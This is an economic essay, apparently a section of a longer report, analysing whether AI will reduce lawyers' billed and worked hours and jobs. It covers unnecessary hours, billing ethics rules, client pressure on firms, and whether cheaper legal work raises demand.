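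Miranda leaves open whether AI explains the rise. AI could explain it. In Garicano and Hubbard's model, a partner can support more associates when they can solve more problems without help, and AI may let a third-year associate answer questions that used to go to a partner. The figures are equally consistent with overstaffing, which hourly fees can make profitable. The timing doesn't strongly favour either explanation. The ratio had already reached 1.40 at the end of 2023, when few firms had used language models for long, and the non-equity partners' ratio has been climbing since 2009.

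### How time can disappear without changing the bill

AI could save a lot of associates' time without reducing their firms' income. Thomson Reuters reports that firms collect an average of 85.6% of the value of associates' time, the lowest rate for any group of lawyers. Partners write off much of the rest as learning time or slow work. At an 85.6% rate, a firm whose associate works 1,900 hours is paid for the equivalent of about 1,630. AI could remove at most the other 270 hours without reducing the firm's income, and the real number is lower because discounts and unpaid invoices account for part of the gap.

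This saving would not appear in invoices, and it would appear in time sheets only if the associate did no other work in the 270 hours. Thomson Reuters thinks firms are automating work that clients weren't paying for and keeping associates busy on more valuable tasks. That would explain how firms can report large savings from AI while revenue, hours and headcount all grow, but Thomson Reuters did not measure how many written-off hours AI has removed.

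Recent rate increases can offset only a small drop in billed hours. Stephen Embry, a lawyer who writes about technology, gives an example in Above the Law's *Less Hours Worked & Fewer Lawyers Needed*. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends 25 hours on a brief earns $7,500. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours, the lawyer has to charge $750 an hour to earn the same. Actual rates rose 7.3% in 2025, enough to offset a 6.8% drop in hours. Even the 9.8% rise at Am Law 100 firms in early 2026 would offset only an 8.9% drop.

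US law firm revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026), which attributes the growth to record rate increases, strong demand and longer hours per lawyer. Revenue would have fallen sharply if AI had cut billed hours by a quarter and nothing had replaced them. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that "AI-related work" lifted demand. That presumably means legal work about AI, such as contracts and disputes, which would add hours regardless of how much time lawyers save by using AI.

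### Cheaper work that clients then buy

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026), Gary Wingens, chair of the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a case in which AI created work for the firm. A client had turned down a large project because of its price. AI later let the firm cut the expected cost by about 70%, even though its rates had risen, and the client went ahead. If rates had risen 20% in the meantime, AI would have increased the firm's hours on this project from zero to a quarter of the original quote.

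Wingens expects the same in litigation. A company may give up a good claim because document review would cost millions, and cheaper review would make the claim worth bringing. He concedes that clients will use the same tools to do more routine work themselves. He has an interest in the argument as head of a firm and, as he says, as the father of two lawyers and a law student. One project that a firm's chair picked as an example doesn't show how often cheaper work attracts new buyers.

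Two software companies published reports in October 2026 that seem to conflict. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), Clio says AI is raising billable hours, and Everlaw says in-house lawyers are using AI to cut back on outside counsel. Each conclusion suits the company that published it. Clio sells billing and management software to law firms, mostly small ones, whose owners would like AI to bring in more fees. Everlaw sells discovery software, which corporate legal departments have more use for if they keep the work in-house.

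Both claims could be true. A small firm with clients waiting can use the time it saves to do more billed work, and software that records short calls and emails would raise billed hours even if lawyers worked no longer than before. A large company, on the other hand, can do its own first review of documents. The outside firm's hours then fall by more than the total hours spent on the case, because someone at the company now supervises the software. Treating the firm's whole drop in billing as lost legal work would exaggerate AI's effect on employment.

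### Charging for time that AI saved

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee said that lawyers who use AI and bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the facts for a pleading may bill those 15 minutes plus the time spent reviewing the draft, but not the hours it would have taken to write the draft without AI. The opinion extends the committee's 1993 reasoning about recycled work.

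Under the opinion, a firm should also normally treat a general-purpose AI tool as overhead, like its word processor, though it may pass on the actual cost of a tool that charges for each use if the client has agreed. Lawyers may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that they will use for all clients, unless the client asked for that tool and agreed to pay for the learning. If AI makes a task much faster, charging the same fixed fee as before may be unreasonable. The opinion is advice, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

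If the associate in Couture's example charges $600 an hour, spends 15 minutes on the inputs and takes an hour to check the response, the rule cuts the bill from $9,600 for 16 hours to $750. The firm would have to charge $7,680 an hour to make up the difference, so it has a strong incentive to fill the other 14.75 hours with something else.

The opinion prohibits billing the old 16 hours when the lawyer worked fewer. It does little to stop a firm from filling the freed time with research the client does not need, because such research is hard to prove unnecessary. It also lets firms raise their rates as long as the total fee is reasonable, which is how one of Couture's interviewees expected to recover the value of AI. The advice on fixed fees weakens their main attraction, because a lawyer gains less from working faster if the fee then has to come down.

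### Clients ask where the savings went

AI has not replaced hourly billing so far. Thomson Reuters found that 90% of the money companies spend on outside lawyers still goes through ordinary hourly arrangements. According to 2025 surveys, more than 80% of senior corporate lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI, and most did not know whether or how those firms used it.

LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) reported in September that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup were now pressing major law firms to show how AI had affected their bills. Citigroup had begun asking firms that bid for its work to explain their savings from AI. Morgan Stanley was moving much of its outside work towards competitive bidding and alternative fees, including fixed fees. Banks are unusually powerful clients with large legal departments, so smaller companies may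 not ask for this information or may not get it.

A firm that wants to keep Citigroup's work now has a reason to find savings and attribute them to AI. For example, it might cut a bill by 10% by no longer sending a second associate to depositions and by making better use of its old research, then credit its new software in its proposal. The client would have no reason to object, because the saving is real. But an estimate of AI's potential based on such proposals would include hours that the firm could have cut in 2015 without the software.

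Fixed prices would make it even harder to separate the hours saved by using AI from those saved by cutting unnecessary work. A firm would have a reason to do both, and its bills would not show how many hours either change had saved.

### The cuts at Baker McKenzie and Clifford Chance

Firms have blamed AI for some job losses, though mostly not among lawyers. Baker McKenzie, one of the world's largest firms, announced it would cut hundreds of business professional roles because of AI and other changes in how it operates. ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?* reports that recruiters and consultants who spoke to Law.com doubted AI was the main cause and pointed to high overheads and existing inefficiency. Cat Casey, who works for a technology conference company, called AI "a very convenient boogeyman to blame", and Jennifer Johnson of the consultancy Calibrate Strategies called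 it an "accelerant" that had exposed inefficiencies.

Baker McKenzie's staffing figures suggest that it had room to cut even 900 jobs without any new technology. In 2024 the firm had more than 12,000 people, the most of any firm in the Am Law 200, and 62.1% of them were not lawyers, compared with an average of 48.5% for the Am Law 100. Taking 12,000 as the total, it had about 4,550 lawyers and 7,450 other staff. At the average ratio, the same number of lawyers would have had about 4,280 other staff, or some 3,200 fewer, so 900 cuts would close less than a third of the gap. A high ratio does not prove waste, however, since a firm may employ people for work that its competitors buy from outside suppliers.

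Clifford Chance, a large international firm based in London, announced job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as one of the reasons. The ABA Journal describes the cuts as staff layoffs, a term that in law firms usually excludes lawyers. Perkins Coie also laid off staff in the same period.

AI may have contributed to the cuts in business staff. Much of their work is writing, summarizing and processing information, which language models do well, and Goldman Sachs's economists rated office and administrative support as even more exposed to AI than legal work. But clients do not normally pay for marketing or finance staff by the hour. Firms cover these staff as overhead through their hourly rates, so cuts to those departments, whatever the cause, are not evidence of how many litigation hours AI has replaced. Couture's interviewees expected to add some business staff, including data scientists and AI engineers.

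### Telling AI savings from the removal of old waste

AI projects often change how a firm works. Couture observed that many of the pilots forced firms to examine procedures nobody had looked at closely for decades, and one interviewee said that before AI no one had wanted to discuss changing the business. Comparing hours before and after such a project therefore can't separate the effect of the software from that of the reorganization. Remus and Levy had the same problem with one of their estimates, which came from an earlier study of a bank that had switched to digital check images and reorganized its staff at the same time.

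Suppose a firm could answer a complaint in four ways. The hours are hypothetical.

| How the associate prepares the response | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from scratch | 16 | 3 |
| Adapting a good template | 5 | 1 |

A firm that goes straight from the old method to a template with AI saves 15 hours. The template alone would have saved 11 of them, though the firm will probably credit the software with all 15. A rival that already used the template saves only 4 hours by adopting AI. The first firm's savings are therefore a poor guide to the second's, even though the task ends up taking an hour at both.

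The split also depends on which change comes first. If the first firm had added AI before the template, it would have credited AI with saving 13 hours and the template with saving two. Both remove many of the same hours, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the savings. A useful forecast of jobs would compare AI with the best method that firms would otherwise have adopted, which can't be determined from records of what they used to do.

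A large firm could use its own cases to test whether savings come from AI or from better management. It would give every team the same templates and staffing rules, then give AI to randomly chosen teams some months before the others. It would have to record all the time lawyers worked, including hours that partners later cut, and sort it by task. If AI caused the savings, the teams that had it should spend fewer hours on drafting and document review. A fall in the number of lawyers who sit silently through depositions would point to better management, as would a fall in hours on teams still waiting for the software. The firm would also have to check the quality of the work and count how many cases each team took on with the time it saved.

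The best comparison for the cuts in business staff would be with firms that had equally large support departments but adopted AI later. It would also help to know whether the work stopped, went to software, or moved to cheaper staff elsewhere, since only work that went to software would be an AI saving.

Few firms seem ready to do any of this. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that BARBRI, a company that trains lawyers, interviewed ten leaders at nine firms and found that nearly all had given lawyers AI tools but almost none could measure what had changed in their work. BARBRI would gain if firms decided they needed more training, but a firm with good measurements would have a strong reason to show them to Citigroup.

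## How unnecessary hours change estimates of the jobs AI could replace

Few firms can measure what AI has saved them, so the simplest way to estimate how many jobs it could replace is to apply the time saving from an experiment to the hours lawyers bill. This estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how many of the billed hours were never worked or were unnecessary, and on what firms do with the unnecessary hours once they adopt AI.

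### The cut in worked hours

Let n be the needed hours behind a bill and u the unnecessary ones, so that the lawyers worked n + u hours. Suppose AI saves a share s of the needed time, and the firm drops a share k of the unnecessary hours, for whatever reason. Worked hours then fall by

(s·n + k·u)/(n + u)

Hours billed but not worked are left out because firms employ nobody to work them. Hours that offset the other side's work are part of n, since each client is right to pay for them while the other side keeps fighting.

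The result is an average of s and k, weighted by the numbers of needed and unnecessary hours. Unnecessary hours therefore raise the estimate above s only if k is larger than s. If firms keep all their unnecessary hours, the estimate is below s, and it falls further as these hours increase. So a wasteful bill does not by itself mean that more jobs are at risk.

Take a hypothetical invoice of 100 hours, of which 5 were never worked, 20 were worked but unnecessary and 75 were needed. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time spent on needed work, which is within the range that experiments have found. Applying 30% to the whole bill would give a saving of 30 hours. If the firm keeps all its unnecessary hours, AI saves 22.5 of the 95 hours worked, or 23.7%. If the firm also cuts all the unnecessary hours, hours worked fall by 42.5, or 44.7%, but the firm could have cut 20 of those hours without AI.

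Many cases would fall in between. An associate who repeats a colleague's research will repeat it faster with AI, so k for that task is about equal to s. An associate who sits silently through a seven-hour deposition will still be there for seven hours, so k is zero.

The table repeats the calculation under different assumptions. In the middle column, AI speeds up unnecessary work as much as needed work of the same kind.

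| Case | Worked hours | Cut if unnecessary hours stay | Cut if AI only speeds them up | Cut if they all go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves 30% of needed time | 95 | 23.7% | 30% | 44.7% |
| AI saves 13%, as Remus and Levy estimated | 95 | 10.3% | 13% | 31.3% |
| AI saves 30%, with 10 written-off hours added | 105 | 22.6% | 30% | 47.3% |
| AI saves 30% on average, with all unnecessary hours in the tasks it does best | 95 | 19.5% | 30% | 40.5% |

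Remus and Levy assumed that every billed hour was necessary, so their 13% matches the middle column. The less time AI saves, the more the estimate depends on unnecessary hours. In the last column of their row, about 30 hours are cut, and two thirds of those could be cut without software.

The ten written-off hours in the third row are six hours of slow work by a junior associate and four hours of useful calls that nobody recorded. Ten hours in 105 is roughly typical, since Thomson Reuters found that firms collect 90.3% of the value of their working time, measured at negotiated rates, though some of the remaining 9.7% is unpaid invoices. Adding these hours barely changes the percentages, but it raises the largest possible cut from 42.5 hours to 49.7.

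The last row assumes that AI saves 50% of the time on half of the work, such as research and drafting, and 10% on the other half, such as hearings and calls. If the unnecessary hours are all in research and drafting, both extreme estimates of the labour AI could replace fall, because that half of the work then contains only 27.5 needed hours for AI to speed up, instead of the 37.5 it would contain if the unnecessary hours were spread evenly. However, the unnecessary hours are also more likely to shrink, since AI at least halves the time a pointless search takes.

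Finally, lawyers may fill the time AI saves with other work, in which case total hours would not fall, whatever AI can do. If they spend the 22.5 hours on useful analysis, the client gets a better case for the same money. If they spend them on work the client does not need, the unnecessary hours rise from 20 to 42.5, or 45% of the total. A researcher who measured u a year later would find more waste than before and might conclude that more jobs were at risk.

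### How large the unnecessary share could be

No study measures u directly. To do that, someone would have to give tasks from a large firm's closed cases to independent lawyers who knew the field and compare their hours with the firm's. The existing evidence on large-firm litigation is consistent with values of u from about 2% of worked hours to about a third.

The low end of the range comes from the cuts that fee examiners usually agree with firms. It is probably too low, because examiners rarely have time to judge how long a task should have taken. The strongest hint of a large share is from criminal defence in South Carolina, where lawyers reported 48% fewer hours under a flat fee and their clients did no worse. But in North Carolina a much smaller fall in hours came with more convictions, and corporate clients can take their next case to another firm if they see waste. A third is therefore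 a generous upper limit for large firms. Both ends of the range are judgments, as is any figure between them, including the 21% in the example (20 of 95 worked hours).

The next table keeps s at 30% and changes only the unnecessary share.

| Unnecessary share of worked hours | Cut if they stay | Cut if they all go | Part of the larger cut that needs no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 31% | 6% |
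| 10% | 27% | 37% | 27% |
| 21% | 24% | 45% | 47% |
| One third | 20% | 53% | 63% |

If the true share of unnecessary hours is near 2%, forecasters can ignore them and focus on measuring s. If it is near a third, what firms do with those hours matters more than how good the AI is. Moving s from 12% to 37%, roughly the range in the experiments, would then change the estimate by 17 percentage points, while moving k from zero to 100% would change it by 33.

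### Two readings of inefficiency

On one reading, inefficiency increases the number of jobs that could be cut without losing output, because a firm could drop every unnecessary hour and a fully informed client would not miss it. If the question is what share of its lawyers the firm could cut and still produce the same output, k is 100% by definition, and the answer in the example is 44.7% rather than 30%. Unnecessary hours are also easier to eliminate than needed ones, because nobody has to check an AI's version of an unneeded memo.

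AI may also help clients find the waste. Until recently, the only way to check how long a memo should have taken was to pay another lawyer. An in-house lawyer who gets a usable answer from an AI tool in 20 minutes has good reason to ask why the firm billed 20 hours for the same question. This scrutiny could raise k even at firms that use little AI themselves.

The other reading is that AI may not remove unnecessary hours, because it does not change the incentives that produce them. Clients could already refuse to pay for a second associate at a deposition. Templates, budgets and invoice reviewers have been available for decades, and all of them cost less than rebuilding a firm around AI. Unnecessary hours probably survived these remedies because partners profit from them and associates need them to reach their targets. Curl and colleagues similarly argue that hourly billing reinforces the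 growth in legal work, because firms pay and promote lawyers for their inputs.

AI may increase the waste, because an associate who finishes a brief early still has an hours target to meet. Suppose the firm in the example fills half of the 22.5 saved hours with new unnecessary work. Worked hours then fall by only 11.8%, and the unnecessary share of them rises from 21% to 37%.

The argument from survival is weaker than it looks, though. Some waste has lasted because finding it cost more than it would have saved, and AI makes invoices much cheaper to check. Clients also gained bargaining power after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Thomson Reuters, corporate legal departments hired lawyers whom large firms had laid off, and those lawyers knew how firms put their bills together. Clients began to study invoices closely, and the share of fees that firms collected fell and stayed low for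 nearly a decade. That decline shows that firms were paid less for their hours, but not that they worked fewer of them.

The two readings differ mostly over k, partly because the first is about how many hours could be cut and the second is about how many will be. The gap is unlikely to close while companies still pay for most outside legal work by the hour. For the next few years, an estimate that assumes most unnecessary hours will remain is the better forecast of what firms will do.

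### What could remove the unnecessary hours

Fixed fees would change the incentive most directly. At $700 an hour, the firm in the example would bill $70,000. If it charged that amount as a fixed fee and cut its work to 52.5 hours, it would earn $1,333 for each hour worked, so partners would want to find the waste themselves. But they might also cut needed hours, as some criminal defence lawyers apparently did.

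Companies have been slow to switch from hourly billing. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Law comparison in which 39% of firms predicted that AI would shift them towards other ways of billing, but only 9% later saw this happen. Part of the difficulty, according to Thomson Reuters, is that clients ask firms to propose new pricing, but firms complain that the clients' purchasing staff divide the fixed price by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rates. A firm that expects this has little to gain from working out a fixed price.

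Clients could also do more of the work themselves. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) sets out when this pays. If keeping the expertise in-house costs F a year, and each unit of work costs c in-house or p from an outside firm, a company should do the work itself when it needs at least F/(p − c) units a year.

Unnecessary hours at an outside firm give the client a reason to bring the work in-house. Suppose the expertise costs $600,000 a year to keep in-house, plus $200 for each hour of work, and an outside firm charges $700 an hour. If every billed hour were needed, the company would save money by doing the work itself only if it needed more than 1,200 hours a year. But in the example it pays for 100 hours to get 75 needed ones, so each needed hour costs $933 and the threshold falls to 818 hours.

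AI can raise or lower the threshold. If it cuts the time for needed work by 30% both in-house and at the firm, and the firm keeps charging as much as before, the threshold falls again, to 756 hours. If the firm instead bills the reduced time for needed work but keeps billing its unnecessary and unworked hours, the invoice drops to 77.5 hours and the threshold rises to 1,029. The client then has less reason to take the work away, even though the firm has not removed any waste. Passing on some of the savings from AI may therefore be the easiest way for a firm to keep billing unnecessary hours.

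Evidence is mixed on whether clients are leaving law firms. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *AI & the Legal Profession* reports that 65% of legal departments are taking work in-house, and that the share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers has dropped from 58% to 37%. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear shift in US employment data. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers.

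Those data end in 2024, and headcount is an imperfect test. In-house lawyers who use AI may take on more work without any new colleagues. That case matters most for jobs, because hours would leave the law firms and few of them would reappear at the client. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI's limits may explain the lack of movement. On a benchmark of complete legal tasks made by the legal AI company Harvey, the best model met every requirement on about 25% of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7% in May, so this explanation may not hold for long. Zhang and both colleagues work for micro1, which publishes its own legal AI benchmarks.

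New kinds of firm are another possibility. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market*, established firms mostly use AI to protect their margins, while some firms built around AI charge for outcomes, so clients benefit when the work takes less time. A firm with no history of hourly billing has no reason to keep a silent associate at a deposition. Most US states allow only lawyers to own law firms, which makes such businesses harder to finance. Arizona dropped the restriction, and Curl and colleagues report that the number of businesses authorized there grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment, but the number fell from 39 to 11 after the state tightened its rules.

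Competition of this kind will probably reach large-firm litigation last, because a company defending a billion-dollar claim is unlikely to change firms to avoid paying for an unnecessary memo. In the model that Zhang and colleagues propose, better and cheaper alternatives first attract the clients who care most about price. The remaining clients care less, so the expensive firm can raise its prices even as it loses work. In 2025, revenue at the hundred largest US firms rose 13.0%, while billable hours at the 50 of them in Thomson Reuters' data rose 0.1%. These figures fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that clients were continuing a move to cheaper firms that began years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

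LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that AT&T is reducing the number of outside firms it uses. That might remove more waste than a new competitor would, because the remaining firms have more of AT&T's work to lose.

### Whether AI deserves the credit

If a firm adopts AI and its hours fall by 44.7%, whether it is fair to say that AI replaced 44.7% of the labour depends on what the number is for.

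A firm deciding whether to buy the software should count only the 22.5 hours it saves on needed work, plus any unnecessary hours that the firm could not have removed more cheaply. Some waste belongs in that second group. For example, an associate may repeat a colleague's research because she doesn't know he did it, and she could find his work with a tool that searches the firm's files. The silent associate's hours don't count, because a partner can send him back to the office without any software.

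Employment forecasts should use a broader measure, because a lawyer who loses a job is unemployed whether software did the work or the client used it as an excuse to stop paying for the work. But the forecasts should leave out hours that would have disappeared anyway. Suppose clients were already cutting one of the example's unnecessary hours each year. After five years, 15 would be left. If the spread of AI then leads clients to reject those too, it accounts for 37.5 of the lost hours, not 42.5.

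A savings figure that includes unnecessary hours is misleading as a measure of what AI can do, especially as a basis for predicting future savings. Better models can raise s year after year, but a firm can remove an unnecessary hour only once. After the 44.7% cut, the firm in the example works 52.5 hours, all of them needed. If a later model saves another 30% of needed hours, the firm's total falls by 30%, not by the 44.7% that extrapolating from the first cut would predict. It would be better to publish the savings on needed work separately from the unnecessary hours removed, but few people who sell AI or use it in negotiations have much reason to do so.

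### Hours are not jobs

Suppose a litigation practice has 95 lawyers who each work 1,900 hours a year, with the same mix of hours as the example. If AI saves 22.5 hours in every 95, the practice could do the same work with 22.5 fewer lawyers, or keep all 95 and have each work 1,450 hours a year, about 30 hours a week over 48 weeks.

Some of the saving seems to reach workers as free time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers across the economy and found that those who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less time on average. Across all workers, including non-users, the reduction was 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a small group reported reductions of more than 20%. If the 95 lawyers worked 3.8% less, that would use up 3.6 of the 22.5 jobs' worth of hours. Lawyers' hours may well fall by less than that, because partners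 use long hours to decide whom to promote.

Firms also need enough lawyers for their busiest weeks. A case that needs five lawyers at trial needs all five even if AI has reduced their work in the preceding months, and a firm can't cut a position just because each lawyer on a team has a fifth less work. But it can gradually hire fewer people, so the first sign of replacement would probably be smaller classes of new associates rather than layoffs.

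Some of the unnecessary hours may be training. The associate who sat silent through the deposition may have been learning how to question a witness. A client has no reason to pay for that, so the hours count as unnecessary, but the firm will need someone who can take depositions ten years from now. Curl and colleagues note that AI could disrupt how junior lawyers build expertise by taking over entry-level tasks. If 5 of the 20 unnecessary hours in the example are training that somebody has to provide, the largest cut that would not eventually reduce output is 37.5 hours, or 39.5%.

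Firms may move this time off the invoice instead of eliminating it. LawFuel reports that Ropes & Gray, a large US firm, is giving its junior lawyers 400 hours to learn AI, about a fifth of a typical year's billable target. A forecast based on bills would leave out those hours of real labour.

### Whether cheaper legal work brings in more of it

All of these estimates hold the amount of legal work fixed. Chang, a research fellow at New York University's law school, argues in the NYU Law Review Online that this assumption is wrong. His essay applies the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Chang similarly expects AI to increase the total amount of work lawyers do.

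He gives several reasons. Lower costs would bring in people who currently go without a lawyer, and existing clients would ask for more thorough work, which courts and clients would come to expect. AI also creates tasks, such as checking its output for invented cases. He adds that cheaper compliance may encourage governments to write more rules, which would increase the need for lawyers.

If the hours per case fall by 23.7%, the number of cases has to rise by 31% to keep total hours the same. If the unnecessary hours are also removed, so that each case takes 44.7% fewer hours, the number of cases has to rise by 81%. Growth in demand is therefore less likely to protect jobs when there is more waste to remove.

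Whether demand could grow that much depends on how strongly clients respond to price. Suppose AI cuts the hours in a case by 30% and the price falls by the same proportion. If each 1% fall in price brings in about 0.5% more cases, total hours still fall by 16%. If it brings in 1% more, total hours stay the same, and if it brings in 1.5% more, they rise by about 20%. Chang's prediction requires cases to increase by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price. It also requires firms to pass the savings on, because clients have no new reason to sue if firms raise their rates enough to keep the price of a case the same.

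The energy research Chang cites mostly points to a weaker response. One review found that extra use typically cancels 20% to 40% of the saving from greater efficiency, and that for oil, effects on world prices cancel another 20% to 30%. Another concluded that greater efficiency may rarely raise total consumption. If extra legal work cancelled 40% to 70% of a 23.7% cut, hours would still fall by between 7% and 14%. Energy may be a poor guide to lawsuits, but economists have measured the effect most carefully there. He also cites a study of US highways, which found that traffic grew nearly one for one with new capacity.

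Chang's example of cash machines and bank tellers, which Remus and Levy also used, is weaker than it appears. The number of tellers in a branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%, which works out to about 7% fewer tellers in those branches. Total teller employment did rise, but the increase Chang cites is from 1999 to 2009, and general growth in banking could explain it.

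The history of legal technology fits his argument better. Computerized research arrived in 1973, and lawyers responded by researching more thoroughly instead of billing fewer hours. Word processors made briefs longer. By 1998 the committee revising the rules for federal appeals said that computers had made the fifty-page limit "virtually meaningless". Courts can respond by setting stricter limits, so the growth in work is partly a policy choice. These examples also do not separate the effect of the technology from the other causes of growth in litigation.

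The unmet need for legal help is large. Low-income Americans get no help or inadequate help with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a 2022 report that Chang cites. But he concedes that a family in poverty may not be able to afford a lawyer at $25 an hour any more than at $250. He expects the extra demand to come through legal aid organizations with fixed budgets, which could represent five tenants for the cost of one if AI cut the labour in a case by 80%. That would greatly benefit the tenants, but it would not create jobs for lawyers, because an organization with the same budget employs about the same number of people.

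Most of that work also wouldn't go to the lawyers whose hours are at risk. An associate at a large firm who loses a place on an antitrust case could retrain to defend tenants, but only if somebody paid for it, and the salary would be much lower.

Large firms may also get new work from cases involving people without lawyers. Zhang and colleagues found that such people were involved in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoner petitions, up from 11.6% in 2022. Before then the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. The rise was largest in types of cases that require a lot of drafting, which suggests that AI is helping people write their own complaints, though the timing alone cannot prove it. The number of cases in which every party had a lawyer also grew by 21% over those three years, but remained 3% below its 2019 level.

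A company still has to hire a lawyer when the person suing it doesn't have one. There were about 19,000 more of these lawsuits in 2025 than in 2022. If the defendant's lawyers spent 50 hours on each additional lawsuit, that would add about 957,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 500 of the country's approximately 865,000 lawyers. Self-filed lawsuits would have to multiply many times over, or become much harder to dismiss, to offset even a small cut in the hours spent on other cases.
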